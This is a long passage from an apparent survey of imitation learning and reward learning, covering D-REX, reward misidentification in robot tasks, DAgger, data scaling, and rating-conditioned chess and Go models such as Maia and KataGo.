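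*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) removed the need for anyone to rank the games. Its method, D-REX, first clones a policy from unranked demonstrations. It then makes the clone play with different amounts of noise, replacing 2%, 25%, 50%, 75% or all of its actions with random ones. Less noise should mean better play, so D-REX ranks the games by noise level and uses T-REX to learn a reward from the ranking. A feature probably contributes to the reward if it becomes rarer as the noise increases, and probably doesn't if it is equally common at every noise level.

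For each Atari game, Brown and colleagues generated 100 ranked recordings from ten demonstrations. They also added four recordings in which the player did nothing, and ranked these last. Without them, the learned reward often included a small bonus for just staying alive, and some policies remained at the start screen, collecting it.

To check whether D-REX had learned anything beyond survival, they trained another program with a reward of one point per time step.

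| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX | One point per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

In Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, a player trained on the survival reward alone outscored the best demonstration. A high score in these games is therefore weak evidence that the program has learned what the demonstrator wanted. This may also explain why T-REX did as well in Beam Rider with the workers' ranking as with the true one, even though the workers ranked only 63% of pairs correctly. D-REX's results in Enduro and Seaquest are stronger evidence, because it learned to score even though a player in those games can survive indefinitely by doing nothing.

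*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), which proposes a rival method, objects that more noise may not always mean worse play in complex tasks. In chess, more noise almost certainly would mean worse play, but the ranking might be too crude to be useful. Random legal moves lose pieces within a few turns, so the noisy games would show that losing pieces is bad, which is not what separates a grandmaster from a master.

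The paper on D-REX also gives a condition under which the learned player is certain to beat the demonstrators, for rewards that are weighted sums of features:

demonstrators' shortfall > d + 2ε / (1 − γ).

The shortfall is how much less true reward the demonstrators earn than the best possible player. ε is the largest error in the learned reward for any single state, γ is the discount factor, and d measures how far the learned player's feature totals are from the best player's. When γ is 0.99, an error of 0.01 per state raises the required shortfall by 2 points. The guarantee's condition is therefore easiest to meet with weak demonstrators, like those in the Atari tests, and hardest with nearly perfect players.

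### When something else goes along with good play

Suppose game A lasted 60 moves, game B 45 and game C 30. A reward of one point per move ranks the three games correctly without counting pawns or queens. A program trained on this reward would try to prolong its games, much as T-REX did in Pong.

More comparisons help only if some of them distinguish between the two explanations. Brown and colleagues calculate that each random comparison halves the set of wrong rewards that still fit, so seven would eliminate more than 99% of them. But they add that in practice nobody can draw such comparisons at random. If the better game is also the longer one in every pair, no number of pairs will eliminate the reward for length.

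Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, measured how much damage this does. They call a reward misidentified if it ranks new recordings accurately but produces a bad policy. Their main tests used three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target with a jointed arm, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. They made 324 recordings per task by adding noise to an expert program, and used the true reward to label all 52,326 possible pairs. They then fitted a reward with T-REX's formula, trained one policy on it, and trained another on the true reward for comparison.

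| Task | New pairs ranked correctly | Success rate with learned reward | Success rate with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the worse policy a higher total than the better one, so poor training of the policies does not explain the failures. In the reaching task, the worse policy earned 45.0 points and the better one 3.4.

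The bad policy for the reaching task folded the arm and spun it as fast as possible. In the recordings, faster movement correlated slightly with higher reward, so the network learned a small positive weight for speed. Spinning produced speeds far outside the range in the recordings, so even this small weight gave a large reward. The network had correctly ranked recordings with a folded arm below successful ones, but the arm was not spinning in those recordings.

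In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached from the front. The network learned to reward moving the spoon further in that direction rather than moving it closer to the mouth. The resulting policy could carry the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind the head.

Several conditions made the problem worse:

- **Irrelevant inputs.** The reaching policy improved almost steadily as the researchers removed inputs that had no effect on the true reward, such as the joint speeds. Removal did not help with feeding, where the misleading input was the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, which the reward needs.
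- **Missing inputs.** When the reward network could not see what had happened to the food, success in one feeding experiment fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food.
- **Errors in the comparisons.** Policies got much worse when the simulated annotator made mistakes, even though accuracy on new pairs stayed high. Some rewards with 99.5% accuracy produced worse policies than others with 98.5%.

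The last result means that a programmer can't choose between learned rewards by testing them on held-out recordings.

Even a perfect reward would not prevent every failure of this kind. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. Programs trained on the true reward can learn to run right instead of to get the coin.

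### More data, stated reasons and limits on the policy

When Tien and colleagues increased the number of comparisons of the same kind from 780 pairs to 52,326, the success rate rose from 6% to 60% in the feeding task, but only from 4% to 10% in reaching and from 0% to 1% in scratching. In reaching, the true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7 even though accuracy on new pairs increased. Larger networks didn't reliably help either. The scratching policy improved sharply only after the researchers gave the reward network an extra input that directly indicated a successful scratch. The existing inputs already contained all the information needed to work this out, but the network had not learned to do so.

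Wider data can help more if it breaks the link between the misleading feature and good play. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated robot that had to pick up the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red. The researchers then swapped the colours and checked how often the learned reward ranked the correct recording first. Guessing would give 50%.

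| Training data, from camera images | Correct after the colours were swapped |
|---|---|
| Picking task only | 16.7% |
| Four tasks, with the larger cube blue in two of them | 53.3% |
| Four tasks, plus a stated reason for each choice | 96.0% |

The reward learned from a single task clearly favoured red. Adding tasks with the colours reversed brought it only to about the level of guessing. Adding the reason for each choice, here "the cube is larger", made the biggest difference. The program splits its description of each recording into a part that matches the reason and a remainder. It requires the matching part to explain the choice and pushes the remainder to earn the same reward in both recordings.

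In a version without camera images, a reward trained with reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons still reached 78%, compared with 54% for a reward trained on the picking task with no reasons. These conditions were ideal because a program supplied the reasons, which were always correct. Annotated chess games contain similar reasons, such as a note that a move weakens the king, but annotators can be wrong about why a move is good.

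Reward models for language models have the same problem. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) gives an answer's length and style as examples of features that can raise the learned reward without improving the answer. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) trained a reward to pick the odd one out from five foods, four of which always came from the same category, such as fruit. The reward apparently learned "not a fruit", and with other categories it was often no better than chance. Correcting for one feature at a time may not be enough. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that the policy's training then shifts towards exploiting other features.

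Another option is to keep the policy close to the situations in the recordings, where the reward is accurate. Tien and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish those situations from the ones a policy reached, and used it to lower the reward as the policy moved away from the recorded situations. They tried four penalty strengths, and none helped. The policy also learned to exploit errors in the second network, and performance got worse. That network stayed fixed while the policy trained, so the experiment does not rule out a penalty that adapts. In games, strictly limiting a policy to familiar situations would also leave it less room to improve on its demonstrators.

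### Demonstrations combined with fresh comparisons

If the policy moves into situations that the ranking never covered, researchers can collect new comparisons there. Ibarz and colleagues did this in nine Atari games. Their program first imitated the expert tester's games. An annotator then compared pairs of 1.7-second clips of the program's own play. The program fitted a reward to these choices, and the policy trained on that reward before producing the next clips. In most runs the annotator was another program that chose by the true score.

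About 1,000 comparisons were enough to improve on pure imitation in seven of the nine games. Demonstrations led the program to parts of the game that it would not have found alone. Without them, it made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. They also typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. In Enduro, however, the demonstrations hindered the program because it soon played better than the tester.

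To test whether the fresh comparisons mattered, the researchers froze the final reward from a successful run and trained a new policy on it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new policy did much worse than the original. It exploited loopholes in the learned reward, which rose while the game score collapsed. In the original runs, annotators had seen such behaviour as it appeared and marked it down. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation of this kind only with frozen rewards.

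Tien and colleagues got a less encouraging result in what they call a preliminary test. They added comparisons involving ten new recordings from the latest policy, updated the reward and the policy, and repeated this 50 times. The reward still ranked recordings accurately, but the policy still performed badly. The two experiments differed in their tasks, the length of the clips and the amount of training between rounds, and neither shows which difference caused the different results. Fresh comparisons would be easy to get in chess, where a strong engine could rank the new policy's games.

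Comparisons are also a poor way to show how much better one option is than another. An annotator who prefers 11 points to 10 gives the same answer as one who prefers 100 to 10. This partly explains why the combined method scored only about 500 in Seaquest, where the tester averaged 74,374. The program never learned to bring rescued divers to the surface, which earns far more points than shooting enemies.

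Human annotators mislabelled 5% to 10% of the clips, which did little harm in most games, but they also judged clips by things the game doesn't score. In Pong and Breakout, they favoured clips in which the paddle hit the ball, and the program sometimes let a ball go by because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although the score has no penalty for dying, and the program became passive.

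## How many games are enough

Ibarz and colleagues could collect new comparisons whenever their program reached an unfamiliar part of a game. A programmer with a fixed collection of expert games can't do this, so they need to know whether the collection is large enough. The answer depends on what the collection lacks. A program with many adjustable weights can memorise a small collection. Positions from one game resemble each other, so a million positions may hold much less information than a million unrelated ones would. Strong players also avoid many positions that an imperfect copy of them will reach, so adding more of their games provides few examples of those positions.

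### Too few games for the number of weights

A program *overfits* when it learns chance details of the training games that don't recur in new ones. Programmers check for this by keeping some games out of training. If the program's agreement with the training games keeps rising while its agreement with the games kept out falls, it is overfitting.

Hoki and Kaneko's largest shogi evaluation function overfit when they trained it without a penalty on large weights. Their 47,566 games supplied 4.47 million training moves, but the function had 46.7 million weights, more than ten for each move. Its agreement with the training moves kept rising, but its agreement with moves in new games began to fall after about 50 rounds of training.

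Their remedy, *l1-regularisation*, adds 0.00625 times the sum of the absolute values of all weights except the piece values to the objective. This pulls a weight of 1 towards zero as strongly as a weight of 1,000, so a weight stays at or near zero unless the games push it away more strongly. A penalty on the square of each weight would pull less as the weight shrank, leaving most weights small but not zero.

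Bonanza needs such a threshold because it changes every weight by the same fixed step. Without the penalty, an arrangement of pieces that appears in a single game can move its weight as far in one update as one that appears in thousands. After 200 rounds, 0.2% of the weights were zero without the penalty, compared with 96.3% with it. The penalty left about 1.7 million nonzero weights, or one for every 2.6 training moves.

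The smaller functions had less need of the penalty.

| Terms in the evaluation function | Weights | Training moves per weight | Effect of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece values, and a king with one other piece | 60,889 | 73 | Little |
| The same, plus both kings with one other piece | 2,486,839 | 1.8 | Some reduction in overfitting |
| The same, plus a king with two other pieces | 46,709,293 | 0.1 | Prevents the fall in agreement with new games |

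Neural networks can overfit in the same way. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to play chess without search. They took positions from Lichess games and trained the networks to predict Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after each legal move, ignoring the moves the players chose. Networks with 7 million parameters or more overfitted when trained on 10,000 games, but not when trained on 100,000.

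Ten thousand games yield roughly 15 million of these estimates, or about two for each parameter of a 7-million-parameter network. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, trained on 10 million games, or 57 estimates per parameter, and didn't overfit. These ratios are only a rough guide, because the number of estimates a network needs also depends on how much information each estimate carries and how many weights a typical position uses.

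The number of labels per game matters too. After Ruoss and colleagues removed duplicates, each game contributed about 53 positions. Each game therefore provides about 53 labels if the network learns only Stockfish's best move, but about 1,500 if it learns the value of every legal move. A network of 9 million parameters solved 83.3% of a set of chess puzzles after learning the values and 65.7% after learning the best moves. A further test with equal numbers of labels largely confirmed that the difference came from the number of labels. A strong engine can therefore make the same games much more useful for training, but the network then learns the engine's judgement rather than the players'.

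### Positions from the same game

A count of positions can be misleading. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained AlphaGo's *value network*, which predicts the winner from a position, on complete human games from the KGS Go server. The network memorised the results of the games, so its average squared error was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on new ones.

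Successive positions in a game of Go differ by a single stone, and all of them are labelled with the game's result. A network can therefore predict the right result for every position in a training game by recognising a few distinctive groups of stones instead of evaluating who is ahead, but this doesn't help it predict the result of a new game.

Silver and colleagues then took 30 million positions, each from a different game that AlphaGo played against itself. The error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones, so the network had almost stopped memorising.

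The experiment changed the players as well as the sampling, and each network was tested on the kind of games it had trained on. The results of self-play games may be easier to predict, so we can't attribute the whole fall from 0.37 to 0.234 to the use of separate games. The gap between training and test error also nearly disappeared, which is better evidence that using separate games helped.

A formula that statisticians use for clustered samples gives a rough idea of how much information is lost. If each game supplies m positions, and ρ is the correlation between their labels after allowing for what the positions themselves reveal, one game is worth about

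m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent positions. For a Go game of 150 moves, this is 9.4 positions if ρ is 0.1, and only 2 if ρ is 0.5. In the second case, 30 million positions from 200,000 games would be worth about 400,000 independent ones. The formula applies to averages and not to neural networks, so these numbers are only illustrative.

Sampling one position per game wastes most of a small collection. It would have reduced those 200,000 human games to 200,000 positions. A chess programmer today could still get enough positions this way, since Lichess has billions of games. Österlund could safely keep many positions from each game when he tuned Texel, because he had so few parameters to set.

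All the positions in a game share one result, but each has its own move, so moves are less repetitive labels than results. AlphaGo's policy network learned from 30 million positions from human games on the same server and predicted 57.0% of the moves in positions it had not seen. A collection can therefore be large enough for behaviour cloning but too small for learning a value function.

The same problem can spoil a test. If a programmer shuffles all the positions and sets some aside for testing, the training set will contain close neighbours of nearly every test position, and a network that has memorised results will appear accurate. Setting aside whole games avoids this. Ruoss and colleagues took their test games from a different month.

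Different games also share their openings. Hoki and Kaneko used each position-move pair only once per training round. If players chose one opening move 900 times and another 100 times, each counts once, and their opposing effects on the evaluation function cancel out. This worked reasonably well for Bonanza, but it would harm behaviour cloning or maximum entropy IRL, because both depend on the nine-to-one ratio between the moves.

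### Positions the experts never reached

Suppose a cloned policy departs from the expert's choice on 1% of its moves. The probability that it plays 40 moves without departing is 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67, so it departs at least once in about 33% of 40-move games. A departure may lead to a kind of position that is missing from the data. For example, grandmasters usually resign if they lose a knight for nothing, so their games contain few examples of how to continue. A clone that has just lost a knight is therefore more likely to err again, which takes it even further from the data. This difference between the situations in the training data and those the learner meets is called *distribution shift*.

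A learned player can handle positions that weren't in its training games. Only 14.7% of the positions in Ruoss and colleagues' test games also occurred in their 10 million training games, and most of those came from the opening, but the networks handled the new ones well. The risk comes from new kinds of position. A learned player can also depart from the human move without making a mistake. Maia-3 fails to predict 43% of human moves, but many of its choices are ones that other players of the same strength would make.

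Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the errors can compound until their cost grows with the square of the length of the task. Let T be the number of moves, and let ε be the probability that the clone departs from the expert's move in the positions the expert reaches. If each move costs between 0 and 1, then

cost of the clone ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε.

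One factor of T comes from the T opportunities to make a first mistake, and the other from the moves that follow it, each of which may add a penalty of up to 1. The table shows the effect for an ε of 1%, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong move and 0 for the expert's move.

| | 40 moves | 80 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one departure | 33% | 55% |
| Average number of wrong moves if the clone recovers at once | 0.4 | 0.8 |
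| Average number if every move after the first departure is wrong | 7.2 | 25.3 |
| Largest number the bound allows | 16 | 64 |

Doubling the length of a game doubles the number of wrong moves if the clone recovers from each mistake at once, but multiplies it by three and a half if the clone never recovers.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The simplest version of DAgger works as follows.

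1. Train a policy on the expert's games.
2. Let this policy play, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Have the expert state the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, train a new policy on everything collected so far, and return to step 2.

The data then include the learner's own mistakes and the expert's way of recovering from them. After enough rounds, the best of the policies satisfies

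cost of the learner ≤ cost of the expert + uTε + a constant.

Here ε is the error rate in the situations the learners reach, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T, but if the mistake cannot be undone, u can be as large as T and the guarantee is no better than the quadratic one.

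Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game in which the kart can fall off the track. A person demonstrated the steering, and each round added one lap, or about 1,000 images. Behaviour cloning didn't improve with more expert laps, because most laps were very similar and none showed how to recover from the learner's mistakes. DAgger's policy almost never fell off the track after five rounds of training, and never did after 15.

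In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could calculate the consequences of each action. It always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so the recordings never showed what to do when right up against one. A player trained to copy the recordings often got stuck there, and adding more recordings didn't help. With DAgger, the learner also got stuck in early rounds, but the expert's corrections then became part of its training. It later covered about 3,000 of the 4,200 to 4,300 units in an average stage.

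*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a similar limit in simulated driving, where a cloned driver's results levelled off after about 20,000 recorded scenes. A driver trained by reinforcement learning, which practises in the simulator and encounters the results of its own errors, had far fewer collisions and made better progress after only 1,000 scenes. This is consistent with compounding errors holding back the cloned driver, but the second driver also learned from a reward, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of those errors.

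DAgger needs an expert who can answer questions about any position, which the players in an archive can't do. Few grandmasters would label a million positions, but Stockfish can. Ruoss and colleagues' data had part of this advantage without DAgger's repeated rounds, because Stockfish labeled positions from ordinary players' games, including many that it would never have reached in its own games.

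### When long games are not a problem

The quadratic bound assumes that every move after the first mistake can add up to 1 to the loss, but a whole chess game is worth only one point. The clone can lose at most that point after it departs from the expert's play, so its expected loss is no more than its chance of departing. This chance is 0.33 in the 40-move example, and never more than Tε. For a game with a single reward at the end, the worst case for behaviour cloning therefore also grows linearly with the length of the game. DAgger can still do better when mistakes are easy to repair, because u is then much less than one point.

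We can also work out how many games keep the chance of departing low. Suppose the program chooses from K possible policies, one of which is the expert's, and the expert always plays the same move in the same position. The program keeps any policy that agrees with every recorded move. A policy that departs from the expert in more than a fraction q of games has a probability of less than (1 − q)^m of agreeing with all m recorded games. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, no such policy survives if

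m ≥ log(K/δ) / q.

For example, if 10,000 yes-or-no settings define the policy, K is 2^10,000, and about 69,000 games are enough to be 95% sure that the clone departs in at most 10% of games.

The length of a game doesn't appear in the formula. A longer game gives the clone more chances to go wrong, but each recorded game also contains more moves that can expose a bad policy. Length matters only if the program needs separate rules for different stages of the game, which would increase K.

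In 2024, theorists extended this kind of argument to policies trained to give the recorded moves a high probability, the usual objective in behaviour cloning. In their tests in two environments, one of them an Atari game, the gap between the learner and the expert did not grow with the length of the task, and in the Atari game it shrank slightly.

These results don't remove the problem of distribution shift, because they assume that the program can represent the expert's policy. The kart's controller was a simple linear function of the image, so it probably could not have reproduced the driver's steering exactly, however many laps it learned from. Human chess players also vary their moves, and in the worst case, halving the loss then takes four times as many games instead of twice as many.

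### How many demonstrations a reward needs

The answer depends on whether the aim is to play as well as the expert or to know the expert's reward.

To match the expert's play, a method such as Abbeel and Ng's needs only accurate averages of the features. Suppose there are k features, scaled so that each one's total for a game lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the reward's weights add up to no more than 1. If every average is within ε of its true value, a learner that reproduces the averages earns within ε of the expert's reward. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives a sufficient number of games:

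m = log(2k/δ) / (2ε²),

where δ is the accepted chance of failure. The table uses a δ of 5%.

| Features | Accuracy | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.05 | 1,251 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 2,120 |
| 13 | 0.025 | 5,004 |

Adding features takes few extra games, but doubling the accuracy takes four times as many. Abbeel and Ng's own guarantee requires more games, especially when there are many features.

Learning the reward itself is harder. In the maximum-entropy model, the gap in value between two moves depends on the logarithm of how often players choose each one, so the program must estimate these frequencies. If players choose a move with probability p, and the data contain n visits to the position, the typical error in the estimate, as a share of p, is

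√((1 − p) / (pn)).

Estimating how often players choose a move with a relative error of 10% takes about 67 visits to the position if they choose it 60% of the time, 900 if they choose it 10% of the time, and 9,900 if they choose it 1% of the time. The rare moves include the blunders, which show how bad an outcome is. Few chess positions outside the opening occur 9,900 times, even in a very large collection.

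Programmers avoid this difficulty by assuming that the same features matter in every position. Hoki and Kaneko learned their 13 piece values from only 1,000 games. Those games contained 101,898 moves, nearly 8,000 for each value, so each piece appeared in many comparisons. But the estimates depend on that assumption being right, and no number of games removes the ambiguity caused by potential shaping.

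The number of demonstrations can also be a poor measure of the amount of data. IQ-Learn needed only 20 demonstrations per Atari game, but each one can contain thousands of decisions. The expert was also a program, which probably played more consistently than a person would.

### How play improves with more data

In *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023) measured how the results of behaviour cloning change with the amount of data and computation. They used eight Atari games and NetHack, a game in which the player explores a randomly generated dungeon. For each computing budget, they trained networks of different sizes. A larger network uses more computation per example, so it can be trained on fewer examples within the same budget. They found the best size for each budget and fitted a curve through these results.

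The prediction error followed a power law:

error = b + a × C^(−g),

where C is the amount of computation and a, b and g are constants fitted to the results. Each tenfold increase in C removes the same fraction of the error above the floor b. In NetHack, a tenfold budget was best spent on about 2.5 to 3 times as much data and a network 3 to 4 times as large. More data alone would therefore have brought less improvement than more data combined with a larger network.

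A lower prediction error went with a higher game score in every game. In seven of the eight Atari games, the clones reached the expert's average score, and the fitted curves levelled off there. The simpler games generally needed fewer than a billion recorded steps. Once a clone reaches the expert's average score, more recordings from the same expert can't be expected to improve its play.

In NetHack, the clones stopped improving much earlier. Tuyls and colleagues copied AutoAscend, a program that follows hand-written rules, and expanded its recordings from about 3 billion steps to 55 billion. Their best clone scored 7,784, up from the previous best of 4,504 for a program that learned only from recordings. But AutoAscend averaged 17,274, and the fitted curve levelled off well below that score.

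The clone may have lacked information that AutoAscend used. AutoAscend tracks what has happened throughout the game, and the clone's prediction error fell considerably as Tuyls and colleagues let it see more of the past, up to 4,096 steps. The error also fell when they showed the clone the character's inventory, which the original recordings left out. They measured the effect on prediction error but not on the score, so missing information may explain only part of the gap.

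Human chess players also use information that isn't on the board. A version of *Otter* that saw only the position predicted 47.61% of human moves, while the full version, which also received the earlier moves and the time situation, predicted 55.23%. The full version also beat Maia-2's published accuracy with about 31% less data, although the two results come from different tests.

Playing strength in chess also rises with data, at least up to a point. Ruoss and colleagues trained networks of several sizes on 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million games, and each increase in games made them better at solving puzzles. They also compared three larger training runs on the full 10 million games.

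| Player | Elo rating in Ruoss and colleagues' tournament |
|---|---|
| Network with 9 million parameters | 2025 |
| Network with 136 million parameters | 2259 |
| Network with 270 million parameters | 2299 |
| Stockfish, at the setting that supplied the labels | 2711 |

The largest network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level there. In the tournament, its rating was 2299, which is 412 points below that of its teacher, Stockfish. At that difference, its expected score against Stockfish would be about 0.09 points per game. Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether more data and larger networks would close the gap. A player can exceed 2299 without search, since Leela Chess Zero's value network, which learned from self-play, reached 2418 that way in the same tournament.

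Move-matching accuracy has a lower ceiling because, as *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out, even the same amateur won't always play the same move in the same position. But a model may continue to improve after its accuracy stops rising. Suppose again that players choose one move 60% of the time and another 40%. A model that gives these moves probabilities of 90% and 10% has an accuracy of 60%, and so does a model that gives them the correct probabilities. Behaviour cloning minimises the average of −log π(a | s), which is 0.98 for the first model and 0.67 for the second. If both models sample moves from their probabilities, only the second will reach the resulting positions as often as people do.

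## Choosing whose games to learn from

Hoki and Kaneko tested how much the players' strength matters when the number of games stays the same. They trained Bonanza's largest evaluation function five more times, each time on 47,566 games from one rating band at Shogi Club 24, an internet site for amateurs. The original had learned from the same number of games, most of them between professionals. Each amateur version then played 1,000 games against the original, with one second per move. The last column of the table gives the results in Elo points.

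| Ratings of the amateurs | Games won against the original | Elo difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1010–1279 | 33% ± 3 | −123 |
| 1280–1489 | 35% ± 3 | −108 |
| 1490–1769 | 39% ± 4 | −78 |
| 1770–2049 | 43% ± 4 | −49 |
| 2050 and above | 42% ± 4 | −56 |

Learning from stronger players' games made the program stronger, at least up to a rating of about 1800. The margins of error are too wide to rank neighbouring rating bands, and the top two may be equal. But chance would not easily explain the gap of nine percentage points between the lowest and highest bands.

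Everyone in the top band was rated at least 771 points above anyone in the bottom band, but the programs trained on their games were only about 67 points apart. One possible reason is that all the versions looked ahead in the same way, so they could avoid many of the tactical oversights in their training games. Another is that Hoki and Kaneko started each amateur version with the weights of their next-largest function, which had learned from the professional games. Researchers have also trained chess models only on games by players below a rating ceiling, to see whether the models would play above it.

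The professionals also had more time to think, with most getting between one and ten hours each for the game, while the amateurs had 30 seconds per move. The gap of about 50 points between the best amateur versions and the original may therefore come partly from thinking time. This doesn't affect the comparison among the five bands, since all the amateurs had the same time limit.

Even the largest difference, 123 points, is smaller than the gain from a better set of features. Adding the positions of a king and two other pieces to Bonanza's features improved it by about 190 to 300 points. It won 75% to 85% of its games against the version without them, depending on the search depth.

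### One network for each rating band

A practice opponent for a player rated 1200 needs to learn from games by players of about that strength, including their mistakes. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg divided Lichess games into nine bands of 100 rating points, from 1100 to 1999, and trained a separate Maia network on each. They then tested every network on 10,000 new games from each band, with both players rated in that band.

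Each network was most accurate near the band it had trained on and less accurate above and below it. Weakened engines showed no such peak. Every depth-limited version of Stockfish predicted strong players better than weak ones, and versions of Leela Chess Zero from early in its training were about equally accurate at every level. Training on a band therefore captures habits of its players that weakened engines lack.

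One drawback of separate networks is that each learns from only part of the games, although most of what it has to learn, such as how the pieces move and what a fork looks like, is the same at every level. *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* (Kuboki, Ogawa and colleagues, 2025) adds that networks trained independently can be inconsistent with each other. When a teaching program switches from the 1400 network to the 1500 network, its predictions may change for reasons unrelated to strength.

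### The rating as an input

*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine networks with one that learns from players of all levels and takes their ratings as input. It sorts ratings into 11 categories, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. For each category the network learns a *skill embedding*, a list of numbers that changes how it processes the features of the board. The rest of the network is the same for every category, so games at one level can improve predictions at another.

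The combined network's first choice was hardly more accurate, but its probabilities were much better. *Learning to Imitate with Less* compares it with the original Maia networks on 110 players, using the original network closest to each player's rating. Accuracy was 51.3% with the original networks and 51.5% with the combined one. *Perplexity*, the exponential of the average of −log π(a | s), fell from 5.45 to 4.53. A perplexity of 5.45 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice among 5.45 equally likely moves.

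The Go program KataGo gained a similar network in July 2024. Its inputs include both players' ranks and the date of the game, so a user can choose an era as well as a level. The forum announcement *KataGo v1.15.x* says the network can imitate professional play by year, back to 1800. The project's page *Extra Networks* suggests using it to choose which mistakes a pupil should review. Mistakes that players of the pupil's own rank usually avoid are more worth reviewing than those that even somewhat stronger players would make.

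Setting the rank alone does not determine how strongly the program plays, because the network supplies only move probabilities. If the program always picks the likeliest move, it leaves out the occasional blunders that players of that rank make. If it samples from the probabilities, it sometimes plays very unlikely moves. Hsueh and Ikeda (2024), in *Is KataGo HumanSL All You Need for Imitating Human Players' Moves*, found that a setting between these two came closer to the intended strength.

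Policies for different levels can also help estimate a player's rank, which is useful when a collection has no reliable ratings. Kuboki and colleagues calculated how likely a player's moves were under each of ten KataGo policies, from 10 kyu (a weak amateur) to 9 dan (the top rank). They combined these figures with a separate strength estimate and the size of the player's mistakes. Their method identified the correct one of 11 rank groups 80% of the time from 10 games and 92% from 20. Without the policies, the figures were 73% and 86%. Sometimes a policy further from the player's own level was more useful than a nearer one. A 1-dan policy separated 8-dan from 9-dan players more clearly than a 7-dan policy did, because it assigned lower probabilities to the 9-dan players' moves than to the 8-dan players' moves.

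### Giving every level equal weight

Adding the rating as an input doesn't ensure that the network learns every level equally well. Behaviour cloning maximises an average over the training positions, so the most common ratings have the most influence. Monroe and colleagues corrected for this in Maia-3, released in May 2026. They took Lichess blitz games in blocks of 20,000 and sorted them by the average rating of the two players into 22 bins, from below 600 to above 2600. They kept at most ten games per bin, so each block supplied no more than 220 games, or about 1% of the block. Discarding so many is practical only for a site with billions of games.

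Sorting by the players' average rating can put a game in a bin far from either player's level. If Metge and Nagy had played on Lichess with the same ratings, their game would have gone into the bin for 2100 to 2199. The network still receives each player's own rating, so the bin affects only how often such games appear in training.

Maia-3 also replaces the rating categories with a continuous scale. It learns one embedding for a rating of 0 and another for 5000, and mixes them in proportion. For a rating k,

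embedding = (1 − k/5000) × weak + (k/5000) × strong.

A player rated 1500 gets 70% of the first and 30% of the second. The formula can distinguish players rated 2100 from those rated 2700, whom Maia-2 treats alike, but it places all players on a single line from weak to strong. *Learning to Imitate with Less* criticizes an earlier model with the same design, arguing that such a line may not capture differences in style.

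Maia-3's overall accuracy is 57.1%, but its accuracy varies widely with the level of the players. For weak and intermediate players, it seems to level off at around 50%. For very strong players, Maia-3 improved on the best earlier model that doesn't use search by up to five percentage points. Monroe and colleagues explain that weaker players choose their moves for simple reasons but inconsistently, so a better model has little left to learn. Strong players are more consistent, but their reasons are harder to learn.

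The best way to improve a model therefore depends on whose games it is learning from. Making the network larger helped several times more with strong players than with weak ones. Showing a small version the seven preceding positions raised its accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4%, mostly by improving its predictions for weaker players. The earlier moves may reveal something about the individual player that the rating doesn't.

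### What changes inside the network

When Maia-2 blunders at a low rating setting, it may have failed to detect a threat, or detected it without acting on it. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender et al., 2026) tested these explanations on more than a million positions where Maia-2 blunders at the lowest setting but plays the best move at some higher setting and every setting above it.

*Probes* are simple classifiers that use the network's internal numbers to detect whether a position contains a given feature, such as a threat to a particular piece. Probes trained for 172 features were right about 96% of the time, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating setting. The network therefore still represents a threat when it imitates a player who overlooks it.

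The researchers then retrained only the network's output layer, which turns the internal numbers into moves and contains about 8% of the weights. They trained a separate layer for each of 71 features, using the best move as the correct answer, and tested each one on new positions with the same feature.

| Rating setting | Best move chosen by Maia-2 | Best move chosen after retraining the output layer |
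|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 85.4% |
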